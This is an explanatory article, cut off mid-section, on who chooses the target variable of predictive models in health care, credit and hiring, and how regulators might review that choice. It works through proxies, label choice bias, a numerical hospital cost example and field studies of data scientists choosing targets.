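# Who chooses the target variable of a predictive model, and how regulators review the choice

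## What a target variable is and what reviewing it would mean

A predictive model is software that estimates something unknown about a person or a case from facts already on file. Hospitals use such models to pick patients for extra care, lenders to decide who gets a loan, and employers to sort job applicants. Before anyone can build one, someone has to choose a recorded outcome for it to predict, called the target variable. It might be next year's medical bills, a missed loan payment, or the score a manager gave at an annual appraisal. Each is an imperfect substitute for what the organisation wants to know, which is how ill its patients are, which borrowers can be relied on to repay, or who would do the job well.

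A model can predict its target very accurately and still direct help, money or jobs to the wrong people. Somebody inside the organisation chose that target, and regulators of medical devices, credit and hiring may or may not review the choice when they review the model.

### From old records to a decision

Most of these models come from supervised learning, which starts with a file of past cases. A lender, for example, might have records of 50,000 old loans. For each borrower, the file lists features, which are facts the lender knew on the day of the application, such as income and existing debts. It also records the target variable, which here is whether the borrower fell three months behind. Each borrower's value, 1 for yes or 0 for no, is that borrower's label. A training algorithm searches for a formula, called the model, that predicts the labels from the features with as little error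 as possible. A new applicant has features but no label, and the model supplies a score in its place.

Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan give the ideal form of that score in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. Write X for the features and Y for the target. The best possible score for someone with features x is

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of people with those features whose outcome was a 1. A threshold then turns the score into a decision: the lender might refuse everyone above 0.1. Where the threshold should sit depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. More data and better algorithms bring a model closer to r(x), but r(x) is a fact about Y, and creditworthiness appears nowhere in it.

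Accuracy tests use the same labels, so they don't measure whether the target was the right thing to predict. Developers hold back some old cases, score them and compare the scores with what happened. The share of correct predictions can mislead, because a model that predicts no fatal road accident for anyone is nearly always right but useless. Many developers therefore report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen case labelled 1 a higher score than a randomly chosen case labelled 0. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the lender's model has an AUC of 0.8, the borrower who fell behind had the higher risk score in four out of five such pairs.

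Developers use the term "ground truth" for the labels they train and test a model on. For medical devices, the equivalent term is "reference standard", the best available method of establishing a patient's true condition. In employment testing, it is the "criterion", the measure of job performance that a selection test should predict. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) called the vocabulary "wildly inconsistent" even among researchers.

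### How a quality becomes a column in a database

The construct is the quality an organisation cares about but no database records directly. A proxy is a recorded outcome that stands in for it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for each of the three sectors: cost of care as a proxy for medical need, loan default for creditworthiness, and supervisors' reviews for job performance.

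Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) note in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that run predictive models, that no health care dataset has a variable called "future health needs". A model can predict costs instead, since sick people do run up bills, but a patient who can't get to a clinic, or whose doctor orders less, costs less than an equally sick patient who gets treated. A widely used care-management algorithm underrated the needs of Black patients for this reason.

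Finance datasets record events on individual loans, such as missed payments, rather than creditworthiness itself. People miss payments because they lost a job, forgot, or were disputing the bill. Someone at the lender also has to decide how overdue a payment must be to count as late, and over how many months to measure. Two lenders with the same idea of a good borrower could therefore train their models on different targets.

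In hiring, the same goal can lead to different target variables. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that data miners must turn a vague demand for "good" candidates into a question about a measurable property, such as an appraisal score, and that reasonable people will disagree about which property to use. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants personable sales staff but has no way to measure that quality, and so settles for the applicants with the highest predicted sales. A model trained on appraisals would favour people whom managers rate highly, while one trained on sales would favour people who sell, so the two could produce quite different shortlists from the same applications.

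The availability of data often determines the choice of target variable. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call a target for which the data are easy to get a "target of convenience". *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the standard procedure in the social sciences, where a researcher who wants to measure mathematical proficiency designs a test and then collects the scores. Data scientists mostly have to work with data that somebody else collected for another purpose.

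Construct validity, a concept from the social sciences, is how well a proxy captures its construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) break it into smaller questions: whether the measure covers everything relevant, whether it also captures something else, and whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Income, for instance, is a fair proxy for social and economic status, but it misclassifies an artist with a fortune and no salary. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. A regulator therefore can't treat any proxy as simply valid, and a reviewer can't demand the true target, only a better proxy among those the data allow.

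A bad target can also be deliberate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan raise the possibility that a health system that predicts costs wants to cut them. In that case the target fits the goal, and the objection is to the goal itself. An outsider can't tell whether the problem is the target or the goal until the organisation has said what it was trying to do.

### Three faults that look alike

Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on past appraisal scores, and the model disadvantages older applicants. The problem could have several causes, and each needs a different fix.

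One possibility is label error, which means the outcome is the right one but was recorded incorrectly. The personnel office may have pasted a column of scores one row out, so the file doesn't contain what the managers wrote. Correcting the records fixes the problem. Jacobs and Wallach recount a real case of misrecording, though it concerned a benefits calculation rather than a model's labels. The UK's Universal Credit system needed claimants' monthly income but measured it over a rolling one-month window, so a claimant paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month.

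Another problem is unrepresentative data. The scores are accurate, but the firm has employed so few older people that the model has little data about them. Obermeyer and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. The devices are designed to estimate the right quantity but are less accurate for Black patients, probably because developers calibrated them mostly on White patients. Lenders have a similar problem because they only see repayment from the people they lent to. The remedy is more data, or data from different people, although a lender can't get repayment records for loans it never made.

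The remaining possibility is that the model has the wrong target. Suppose the scores are accurate and the data include many older employees, but managers give higher scores to people who stay late, while the employer wants people who do good work. Correcting the records would change nothing, and adding data would, if anything, make the problem worse, because the model would get better at predicting who stays late. The only remedy is to train the model on a different outcome.

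Ordinary checks catch recording errors and unrepresentative data far more readily than a wrong target. An auditor can compare the file with the original forms, count the people from each group, and test accuracy group by group. A model trained to predict the wrong outcome can pass all these checks. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the cost-prediction models they studied predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients, and they conclude that a person has to state the ideal target before the fault becomes visible. They also say that wrong targets were far more common than unrepresentative data in their work, which covered dozens of organisations, mainly in health care, but not a random sample.

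Label error is hard to distinguish from a wrong target when the labels are human judgements. Barocas and Selbst describe managers who give disabled workers lower appraisals than colleagues who perform equally well. Those labels are wrong if the target is "performance", but if the target is "appraisal score", the labels are right and the target is a poor stand-in for performance. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues classify both problems as outcome measurement error. When reviewing a model, it makes more sense to count biased appraisals as a wrong target, because an auditor who checked the data against the managers' own forms would find no errors.

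A proxy can be poor without being unfair. If appraisals measured good work equally badly for everybody, the model would predict good work poorly without favouring any group. Label choice bias is the narrower problem of a proxy that departs from the construct more for some groups than for others. Removing race or age from the features does not cure it, because the difference is in the outcome the model predicts. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call the general gap between outcome and construct "target-construct mismatch" and list it separately from training data that fail to match the setting of use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the gap "proxy-construct mismatch".

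### Disparate impact

Disparate impact is the legal idea closest to label choice bias. It holds that a neutral practice can be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Barocas and Selbst laid out the steps for employment cases under Title VII, the US statute on job discrimination. The claimant first shows the disproportionate effect, and the employer then answers that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. The claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is a practice that serves the same purpose but disadvantages the group less.

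The target variable comes under review when the employer defends its use of the model. According to Barocas and Selbst, a court should first ask whether the trait the employer seeks is job-related, and then how well the model predicts it, so an employer could lose solely because it chose the target carelessly. The choice of target also affects whether there is a disproportionate effect at all, a point that Passi and Barocas take from Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014).

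Federal agencies have been retreating from disparate impact theory. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) described one withdrawal in July, and Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026) reported another in August, at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices. An agency can't repeal Title VII, though, because it is an act of Congress.

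### Four questions for every regulator

An agency can require a great deal of testing without ever reaching the choice of target. Four questions bring out whether it does:

1. Must the firm disclose the target variable?
2. Must the firm justify it?
3. Does anyone compare it with alternatives?
4. Can the regulator order a change?

Proper disclosure of a target variable includes the recorded outcome, its time window and any cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues describe asking the head of a team what its "risk engine" predicts and being told that it predicts risk. The actual target, total medical spending over the next year, was in the vendor's promotional material. A rule that requires a firm to describe only a model's purpose, inputs and accuracy would not make the firm disclose that target.

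To justify the choice of outcome, the firm must say what construct the outcome stands in for and give reasons why it is a fair stand-in. A high AUC does not show that the outcome represents the construct fairly.

Comparison means examining other outcomes alongside the chosen one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) argues for it because, when several proxies are reasonable, a verdict based on one can depend heavily on which one the evaluator picked. At one medical centre, for example, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses and test results in the hospital's records. Measured against those, the existing triage index caught critical conditions better in White patients than in Black patients. A search for less discriminatory alternatives doesn't count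 as comparison in this sense if the firm tries only different features or thresholds and keeps the same target.

The power to order a change of target is the hardest to define. Regulators can often block a product, fine a firm or make it stop using a model, and any of these might lead the firm to change its target, but the power to require a different target is more specific.

The bodies that would have to answer these questions differ by sector and by continent.

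| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Notified bodies: certifiers that national authorities designate and oversee |
| Credit | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the fair-lending rules; bank supervisors and the FTC share enforcement | National authorities; European Banking Authority for guidelines; European Central Bank for the largest euro-area banks |
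| Hiring | EEOC | No single agency: national courts, equality bodies, and labour and data-protection authorities |

The timing of review also differs by sector. Makers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices generally have to satisfy a reviewer before they can sell them, whereas regulators usually review lenders and employers later, in an examination or after a complaint. The EU's AI Act, which applies across sectors, adds requirements for many medical devices and for systems that score borrowers or screen job applicants.

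## What accuracy tests miss, and the arguments over reviewing the target

A model can predict its target perfectly for every group and still put people in the wrong order. Suppose a hospital wants to give extra care to the patients with the greatest need, N. It has no record of need, so it trains a model to predict next year's medical costs, Y. Costs rise with need, but at a rate a that depends on the patient's group:

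Y = a × N

Suppose a patient's cost equals a times their need. In group A, a is 1.0. In group B, where people find it harder to get to a doctor, a is 0.7. If the hospital's model predicts every patient's costs exactly, a score of 7 means a need of 7 / 1.0 = 7 in group A, but 7 / 0.7 = 10 in group B.

| Need | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
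| 10 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

Say each group has ten patients, one at each level of need from 1 to 10, and the programme has five places. The five highest scores belong to four patients from group A and one from group B, so a group A patient with a need of 7 gets a place ahead of a group B patient with a need of 9. If the hospital could rank by need, it would admit both patients with a need of 10, both with a need of 9 and one of the two with a need of 8, and group B would have two or three places instead of one.

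Testing reveals none of this. When the developers compare scores with the costs of patients left out of the training data, the error is zero in both groups. The AUC is 1 at any cutoff between high and low cost. The model is also calibrated in both groups, meaning that patients who score 7 go on to cost 7 on average.

A cleverer test on the same data wouldn't help. At one hypothetical hospital, a is 1.0 for everybody and group B is healthier, with needs running from 0.7 to 7. At another, the groups are equally ill and a is 0.7 for group B. If nothing else on file measures need, the two hospitals have identical records, so any test gives the same result at both, although only the second has a problem. More records of the same kind wouldn't help either. To tell the hospitals apart, someone has to measure need separately, for instance by having doctors examine a sample of patients.

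Accuracy tests can even favour the worse model. Suppose the features reveal a patient's need but not the patient's group. With equal numbers in each group, the best prediction of cost is the average, 0.85 × N, so patients with equal needs get equal scores. An auditor who checked accuracy by group would find that this model overestimates costs in group B and underestimates them in group A. A developer who corrected these errors would bring back the original ranking, which places group B patients below group A patients with the same needs. In practice, features usually reveal something about the group. Last year's costs, for example, are already lower for group B, so a model that uses them will score group B lower even without a column for race.

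The damage occurs because a differs between the groups. If a were 0.7 for everybody, the scores would understate need, but the hospital would still rank its patients correctly. An imperfect proxy can therefore be good enough for a decision. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, go further and argue that a proxy can work as well as the theoretically correct target, or better. Their examples come from marketing. Suppose a firm sends an offer only to customers whose chance of buying would rise by at least 1% as a result. It needs to know whether each customer is above or below that threshold. A large overestimate still leads to the right decision if the true effect is also above the threshold, while a small error that puts the customer on the wrong side leads to the wrong decision.

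However, they judge decisions by total benefit, and a proxy can do well on the total while moving places from one group to another. In the hospital example, the five patients with the highest costs have a combined need of 44, compared with 46 for the five neediest. Selecting patients by cost therefore lowers the total by only about 4%, even though it takes away at least half of group B's places.

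### How the choice of target produces a disparity

Barocas and Selbst argue that a firm can discriminate unintentionally through its choice of target, because targets that look equally reasonable can have quite different effects on a protected group. This can happen even when every label is accurate. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a data-entry firm where output looks easy to measure by counting the data each employee enters. The firm might choose hours at work instead, on the grounds that an unused computer is a wasted resource. Home life may lead men and women to work different hours, so a model trained on accurate records of hours could favour men even if the women enter just as much data. Checking the records cannot settle whether hours are a fair target, because that depends on what the firm needs from its employees.

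The other route is through labels that already contain somebody's bias. Kleinberg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important way for disparate impact to arise by accident. It happens when a model predicts a human judgement, such as a manager's assessment, a customer's rating or a past hiring decision, rather than an external measure of the outcome. The lecture *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) lists "Type III error", a statistician's term for a right answer to the wrong question, among the difficulties of specifying a target.

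### How past decisions shape the labels

The hospital example treats a as a fixed fact about each group. In practice, the organisation's own past decisions also affect the labels. Guerdan and colleagues set this out in *Ground(less) Truth* as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram contains the construct Y*, the recorded proxy Y, the features X, the past decision D, and Z, which is anything the human decision-maker knew that isn't in the records. They use "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for the systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the one in the data.

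One source of this bias is outcome measurement error, the gap between Y* and Y that *a* represents in the hospital example. Four other sources arise when the decision can change the outcome or determine whether anyone sees it.

As an example of intervention effects, suppose some very ill patients got extra care last year and stayed out of hospital as a result. Their records show low costs, so a model learns that patients like them are low-risk, and the hospital withdraws the extra care that kept them well. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and others, which found that models trained this way underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from help.

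Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for some people. Courts, for example, see re-arrests only among defendants they released. Selection bias makes this worse when past decisions favoured some groups, because the model then has few outcomes for the others. Confounding occurs when an unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, a nurse might enrol a patient in the programme because the patient lives alone, which also raises the patient's risk. Standard statistical corrections can't fully remove confounding, because they only adjust for recorded facts.

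The diagram also shows that a target needs to specify a condition. A hospital deciding which patients to help wants to know what would happen to each one without help, and a lender wants to know who would default if it made the loan. "Cost next year" and "default" omit these conditions, so a firm could disclose its target accurately without saying what it was trying to estimate.

Guerdan and colleagues then split model-building into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer decides how to estimate the construct from the recorded data. In the prediction step, an algorithm learns to predict that estimate from the features. Held-out data can test only the prediction step, because nobody has observed Y*. A developer who trains directly on costs has still taken the measurement step, by assuming that Y* = Y.

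The better assumption in the hospital example is Y* = Y / a, so the hospital could keep its cost model and divide group B's scores by 0.7. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that a planner who cares about equality and makes the decisions herself should still train on a flawed measure if it carries any information, and correct for the flaw afterwards. But the hospital would have to know a, which it can't learn from its own file, and it would have to treat scores differently by group, which discrimination law may forbid.

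Guerdan and colleagues also suggest ways to check the measurement step. One is the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and others in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns remain. The hospital example is an oracle test with numbers. Another is outcome cross-validation, in which the developer trains a model on one proxy and scores it against others that experts consider reasonable. This can work well, but only if the proxies don't share a fault. If group B's clinic visits also fall 30% short of its need, visits and costs will agree, but both will understate that need.

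Researchers have mostly set these problems aside. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with a model's help. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy as the construct itself, gave the person and the model the same information, and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes.

### How far selections move between defensible targets

Often a sensible person could defend any of several targets. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measured the effect of choosing one over another. They used a partly synthetic patient dataset that researchers had released after auditing a care-management algorithm. It contains three candidate targets: total costs, avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of active chronic conditions. They trained a linear regression model on each target, used each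 model to rank patients who were not in the training data, and selected the top 3%.

Each model was slightly better than the others at finding the patients who accounted for most of its own target. On three of the outcome measures checked, the selected patients' share of the total differed by less than 5 percentage points between models. The share of Black patients among those selected differed by more than 10 points. In the hospital example, too, the total changes little but who benefits changes a lot.

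An organisation can also blend targets. The team's "index model" adds up the separate predictions, with weights that sum to 1:

score = w₁ × (total costs) + w₂ × (avoidable costs) + w₃ × (chronic conditions)

Public agencies already combine several outcomes into one target. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which ranks homeless people for housing services, sums three predictions for the next 12 months: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency visits. Disclosing such a target requires disclosing the weight on each outcome. Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found 0.05 for total costs, 0 for avoidable costs and 0.95 for chronic conditions. The combined target still captured the outcomes that went into it reasonably well.

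They call a patient ambiguous if some weights would put that patient in the programme and others would not. Nearly 5% of patients were ambiguous. They also kept the target fixed and switched between models that predicted it almost equally well. Switching models could displace slightly more than 2% of selected patients when the target was total costs, and just over 1% when it was chronic conditions. The comparison is rough, because the paper defines the first figure as a share of all patients and the others as shares of those selected. When they selected the top 10%, more than half of the chosen patients were the same under every set of weights. Whether the rest, who could be close to half, were selected depended on the weights.

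These numbers come from one partly synthetic dataset, simple linear models and, for the ambiguity figures, a subset of the data. The study was also meant to cover cases where no target is clearly better, but one of its three candidates is total cost, which the audit had already found to be biased against Black patients. Some of the differences in results between targets therefore reflect a bad target rather than a reasonable disagreement.

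Even so, the results suggest that a search for a less discriminatory alternative may miss most of the available improvement if it keeps the target and only tries different models. Choosing the target's weights can also be abused, because the method that finds the weights most favourable to a group can also find the least favourable. A firm could pick a target because it shuts a group out, and then defend it as reasonable.

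### The case for opening the objective to inspection

Kleinberg and colleagues think algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. A manager asked why she hired someone may lie or may not know, whereas a model can't be built until somebody specifies an outcome for it to predict. They distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which uses past data to produce the screener. Once people have chosen the outcome, the available features and the training procedure, including the past cases used for training, the screener follows more or less mechanically. They therefore think investigators should look for discrimination in those choices, and they want the law to make firms keep the records and open them to examination. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, sees a similar benefit in stating problems formally, which can make an organisation's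 beliefs, values and goals explicit and gives people an opportunity to debate them.

A reviewer with the firm's records could check its choice of target in two ways. The first is to compare the firm's explanation with its history. A firm that trained its model on punctuality might say that it values punctuality most, but years of appraisals and promotions may show otherwise. Kleinberg and colleagues call that kind of conflict a "smoking gun". The second check is to work out how large the hiring gap would have been if the firm had chosen a different outcome from its own data. Kleinberg and colleagues don't think the size of that gap would prove discrimination by itself, though an unusual choice of outcome would suggest it.

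The check against history is good at exposing a pretext but much weaker at catching an honest mistake. A hospital that has always managed its patients by cost would have entirely consistent records, and its model would still underrate group B. Comparing outcomes is more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but it requires the firm to have recorded a better outcome measure and the law to give the comparison weight. Kleinberg and colleagues ask whether the chosen outcome was reasonable, but they set aside whether that is legally relevant.

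Rambachan and colleagues modeled the case for disclosure mathematically. In their model, a regulator oversees many firms, some of which want to discriminate, and the regulator can control only which characteristics the firms use. Suppose an employer considers how far applicants live from the office. Distance might predict who will do the job well, or it might be a way to keep out a group that lives across town. The regulator doesn't know which, so it faces a trade-off. Each extra characteristic it allows could make predictions more accurate at firms that don't want to discriminate, but give the others another way to do so.

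When firms disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, the trade-off disappears. The regulator can see which characteristics predict the outcome, allow those, and ban the rest along with group membership. Discriminatory firms then have to make the same choices as fair ones, and discrimination falls to zero. If firms disclose only the decision rule, the regulator is no better off than if the firms had used no algorithm.

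That is a good argument against settling for partial disclosure, but it has little bearing on bad targets. In the economic model, a firm discriminates only if prejudice changes its choices, so an unprejudiced firm with a terrible proxy doesn't count. Rambachan and colleagues also assume that the firm and the regulator agree on the outcome, though they point to health costs as a case where this assumption fails. Under their rules, a regulator who inspected the example hospital would find features that predict cost, no use of group membership and no ill will, and would leave the hospital's predictive model alone. Disclosure makes it possible to question the target but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

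### Leaving the objective to the firm

A regulator could instead let each firm pursue any lawful objective and judge only the results. The firm knows its own work, and two firms in the same business may legitimately want different things. If Fernández-Loría and Provost are right, a reviewer who insisted on the theoretically correct target might also ban a proxy that leads to better decisions. The approach has some basis in existing law, because disparate impact starts from effects. Gillis and Spiess (2019) consider disparate impact for automated credit pricing in *Big Data and Discrimination*.

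The argument based on the firm's own knowledge is stronger for some mistakes than for others. An employer that trains its model to predict the wrong quality ends up with worse staff, so it has a reason to notice. A hospital that overlooks sick patients in group B may never notice, because the harm falls on the patients.

The larger difficulty is that results alone are not enough to judge the target. In the hospital example, a regulator who counted places would see four for group A and one for group B, and would have grounds to ask why. The hospital could correctly reply that group B's patients cost less. To answer that, the regulator would have to measure patients' need.

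Counting places can also miss the problem. Suppose group B is sicker, with every patient's need multiplied by 1 / 0.7. Its costs are then identical to group A's, so the five places split three to two, as evenly as they can, and there is no gap worth investigating. Yet each group B patient in the programme is sicker than the group A patient with the same score, and other group B patients are left out despite being just as sick as people in the programme. A regulator could find this by measuring patients' health directly, but it would then be reviewing the target, because it would have decided that health is the outcome that counts.

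### Whether a regulator could choose better

The most practical objection to review is that regulators may not know enough. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a private security firm that requires its guards to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, because its head believes guards that fast could catch the suspect in most chases. If the rule excludes more women than men, a judge who has never chased a suspect has to decide whether it reflects what the job requires. Even a shop cashier's output is hard to define, since it could mean how often the till balances, punctuality, how many customers come back, or total sales.

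A regulator that imposed a single target could easily do harm. Its mistake would affect every firm it oversees, whereas firms that choose for themselves at least make different mistakes. Results from Watson-Daniels and colleagues add to this concern because they suggest that the choice among defensible targets can decide who gets a place in a programme. Expertise alone won't settle a disagreement about what the programme is for.

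But most kinds of review require less of a regulator than that. A regulator needs no medical knowledge to require a hospital to disclose that its risk score predicts cost, and little to ask why cost is a fair stand-in for need. Comparing targets takes more skill, but the regulator can make the firm run the comparison on its own data and explain the result. The regulator needs to know better than the firm only when it orders the firm to adopt a particular target.

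In the hospital example, the regulator could require the hospital to have doctors examine a few hundred patients from each group, and to report whether patients with the same score were equally ill. The regulator wouldn't need to know that a is 0.7 to do this.

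## Field studies and interviews: who chooses the target inside organisations

Few researchers have watched a firm choose what its model will predict, such as costs or late payments. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the field would benefit from knowing how data science teams reason about validity while they build a model. The fullest accounts come from four studies, which cover a US company that sells car-finance leads, a European multinational that hires graduates, a US hospital that was testing imaging software, and 15 data scientists in health and education. In each setting, several people shaped the target, and the existing data ruled out many options.

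### From a good lead to a credit score above 500

One of the two researchers behind *Problem Formulation and Fairness* worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The published case concerns a subsidiary, given the pseudonym CarCorp. It collects details of people who want a car loan but have short credit histories or low credit scores (roughly 300 to 600 on a scale that runs to 850), and sells these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

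The business team had to decide what lead quality meant. Some members judged a lead by salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and a business analyst explained that they had narrowed this down to how likely a person was to get finance from a particular dealer. At that point the target was the dealer's decision on finance, and a model would have matched each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

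The data scientists then ruled this target out because they lacked the data to predict it. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and dealers had little incentive to do so. The data scientists advised the business team to start collecting dealers' decisions. In the meantime, both teams looked for something they could predict from the data they had.

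About 10% of the leads came with a credit score, and adding the scores had already improved CarCorp's predictions of who could get finance. The business team wondered whether machine learning could predict the scores for the other 90%. But US credit-reporting law stopped CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent, so it had only ranges, which differed between suppliers. One might report 476–525 and another 451–500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts proposed predicting only whether someone's score was above 500, and this became the model's target. Market research and some received wisdom in the trade suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get finance.

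Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. A score above 500 stood in for a dealer's approval, which stood in for being able to get finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Each replacement made sense to the people involved, but together they changed who would benefit. For example, if one local dealer would have accepted someone with a score of 480, CarCorp would have sent that person's details to the dealer under the original target, but might have sent them to nobody under the later one.

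A model trained on dealers' past approvals would have copied any prejudice in them, while a cut-off based on credit scores might have introduced dealers to people they had tended to overlook. Passi and Barocas therefore don't conclude that the original target was fairer. Discussions at the company were about business needs, the available data and the cost of getting more, and nobody explicitly debated the ethics of the choice.

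The project failed because many people fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cut-off. At best, the models separated them slightly better than chance. Free tax data on incomes by zip code didn't help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but the data scientist couldn't tell whether it would help until the team bought it, and the team decided not to buy it. The company halted the project two months later.

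The company stopped because it couldn't predict the target, and it never tested the doubts about whether a score of 500 was a good measure of quality. With tidier ranges, it might well have gone ahead. By November, the business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, since people have bad credit for thousands of reasons. The explanation no longer included the original question of whether dealers were getting better leads.

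This was one unfinished project at a firm that doesn't lend money itself. Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several of the company's other projects, but they chose this one because the work of defining the problem was especially visible, so it may not be typical even of that company.

### Accuracy limits that held and validity standards that bent

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan and colleagues looked for more general patterns. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with whatever materials are at hand. In late 2023 they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each. Participants described how they had chosen a target on a past project, then worked through an invented project, such as predicting which patients would have high "medical acuity".

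The data scientists weighed five criteria: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, portability (whether the same definition would work at another school or hospital) and resource requirements. When a target fell short on one of these, they used one or more of five strategies to fix it.

Piggybacking means adopting a target that other people have used. One participant, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so. A data scientist can cite precedent when someone challenges the target, but piggybacking can also spread a poor target from one organisation to another.

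Composing means combining several outcomes. A data scientist who wanted to measure "academic work ethic" compared students' grades with what their test scores suggested:

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores

A negative number meant a student was getting lower grades than expected. The measure had some support, since students with low values were more willing to copy homework, and it also correlated with staying at college and graduating. But a student with a job after school could show the same gap. Another participant gave up on a combined measure of student "engagement" because software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. A single outcome they regarded as "hard data" was easier to defend.

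Swapping means replacing the outcome altogether, as CarCorp did. A researcher predicting complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. The model did better partly because some of its features were closely related to the researcher's definition of kidney disease. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for clinical use.

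In bridging, the data scientist predicts an outcome that is easy to measure and checks it against a better measure where one exists. An online tutoring company had reading-test scores from only a small fraction of its schools. Its data scientist used pupils' behaviour in an early lesson as a substitute measure of reading ability and compared the results with the available test scores. A regulator could ask for a similar check from the hospital whose model predicts costs.

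Refining means adjusting a definition without changing the outcome. To define diseases in pets, a data scientist and a vet read clinical notes, found animals that the current rules had misclassified, and changed the rules. They did this 20 or 30 times. The data scientist was content to leave about 10% of cases mislabelled as long as the definition covered the main features of the disease.

Participants were more flexible about validity than about predictive performance. Several had fixed minimums for performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. But people accepted a less valid target if it made the model simpler or cheaper, or if they thought the stakes were low. Guerdan and colleagues found signs of "standard erosion" in several projects, in which a team lowers its standard a little each time it reworks the target. They suggest that performance standards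 held firm because performance can be summarised in one number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

A team that fixes a minimum for accuracy but lets the minimum for validity move favours whichever target is easiest to predict. If it can predict a hospital's costs with an AUC of 0.8 and doctors' assessments of need with an AUC of 0.65, a cut-off of 0.7 means it will drop the assessments, even if they measure need better. Because the rule looks like quality control, the team may never have to explain why it preferred costs.

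One participant did stop a project over validity. The model accurately predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease, and the project had strong support. But doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The participant noticed the mismatch because of a personal interest in biostatistics, so another data scientist could easily have missed it. The participant learned only afterwards that statisticians had a method for such data.

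Guerdan and colleagues argue against making firms fix the target in writing before they train a model, as a regulator might, because data scientists discover many of a target's faults by working with the data. They would rather have teams set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start and then adjust the target freely. Teams could then see when they were trading validity for accuracy, and would have grounds to stop if no target met every standard.

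The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, and six of the 15 worked only in academia. They were also recalling their own decisions, which people tend to remember as more orderly than they were. A larger study offers some evidence that the trial and error is common. In *Data-Based Craft*, Hopf, Joshi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 65 data scientists in 25 organisations and found that these data scientists reworked their data, models and products repeatedly and in no fixed order, although the interviews weren't specifically about targets. Language models may now take over some of this work, and *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines whether their analyses estimate the outcome that a decision requires.

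### Who counts as a good employee

Data scientists had less control over the target at a European consumer-goods company with almost 200,000 employees. The company receives more than 10,000 applications a year for about 100 places on its graduate trainee programmes, and its human resources (HR) managers wanted a less biased way to choose trainees. For *Hiring Algorithms*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) observed the work for 726 hours over seven months, including 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and held 50 formal and informal interviews.

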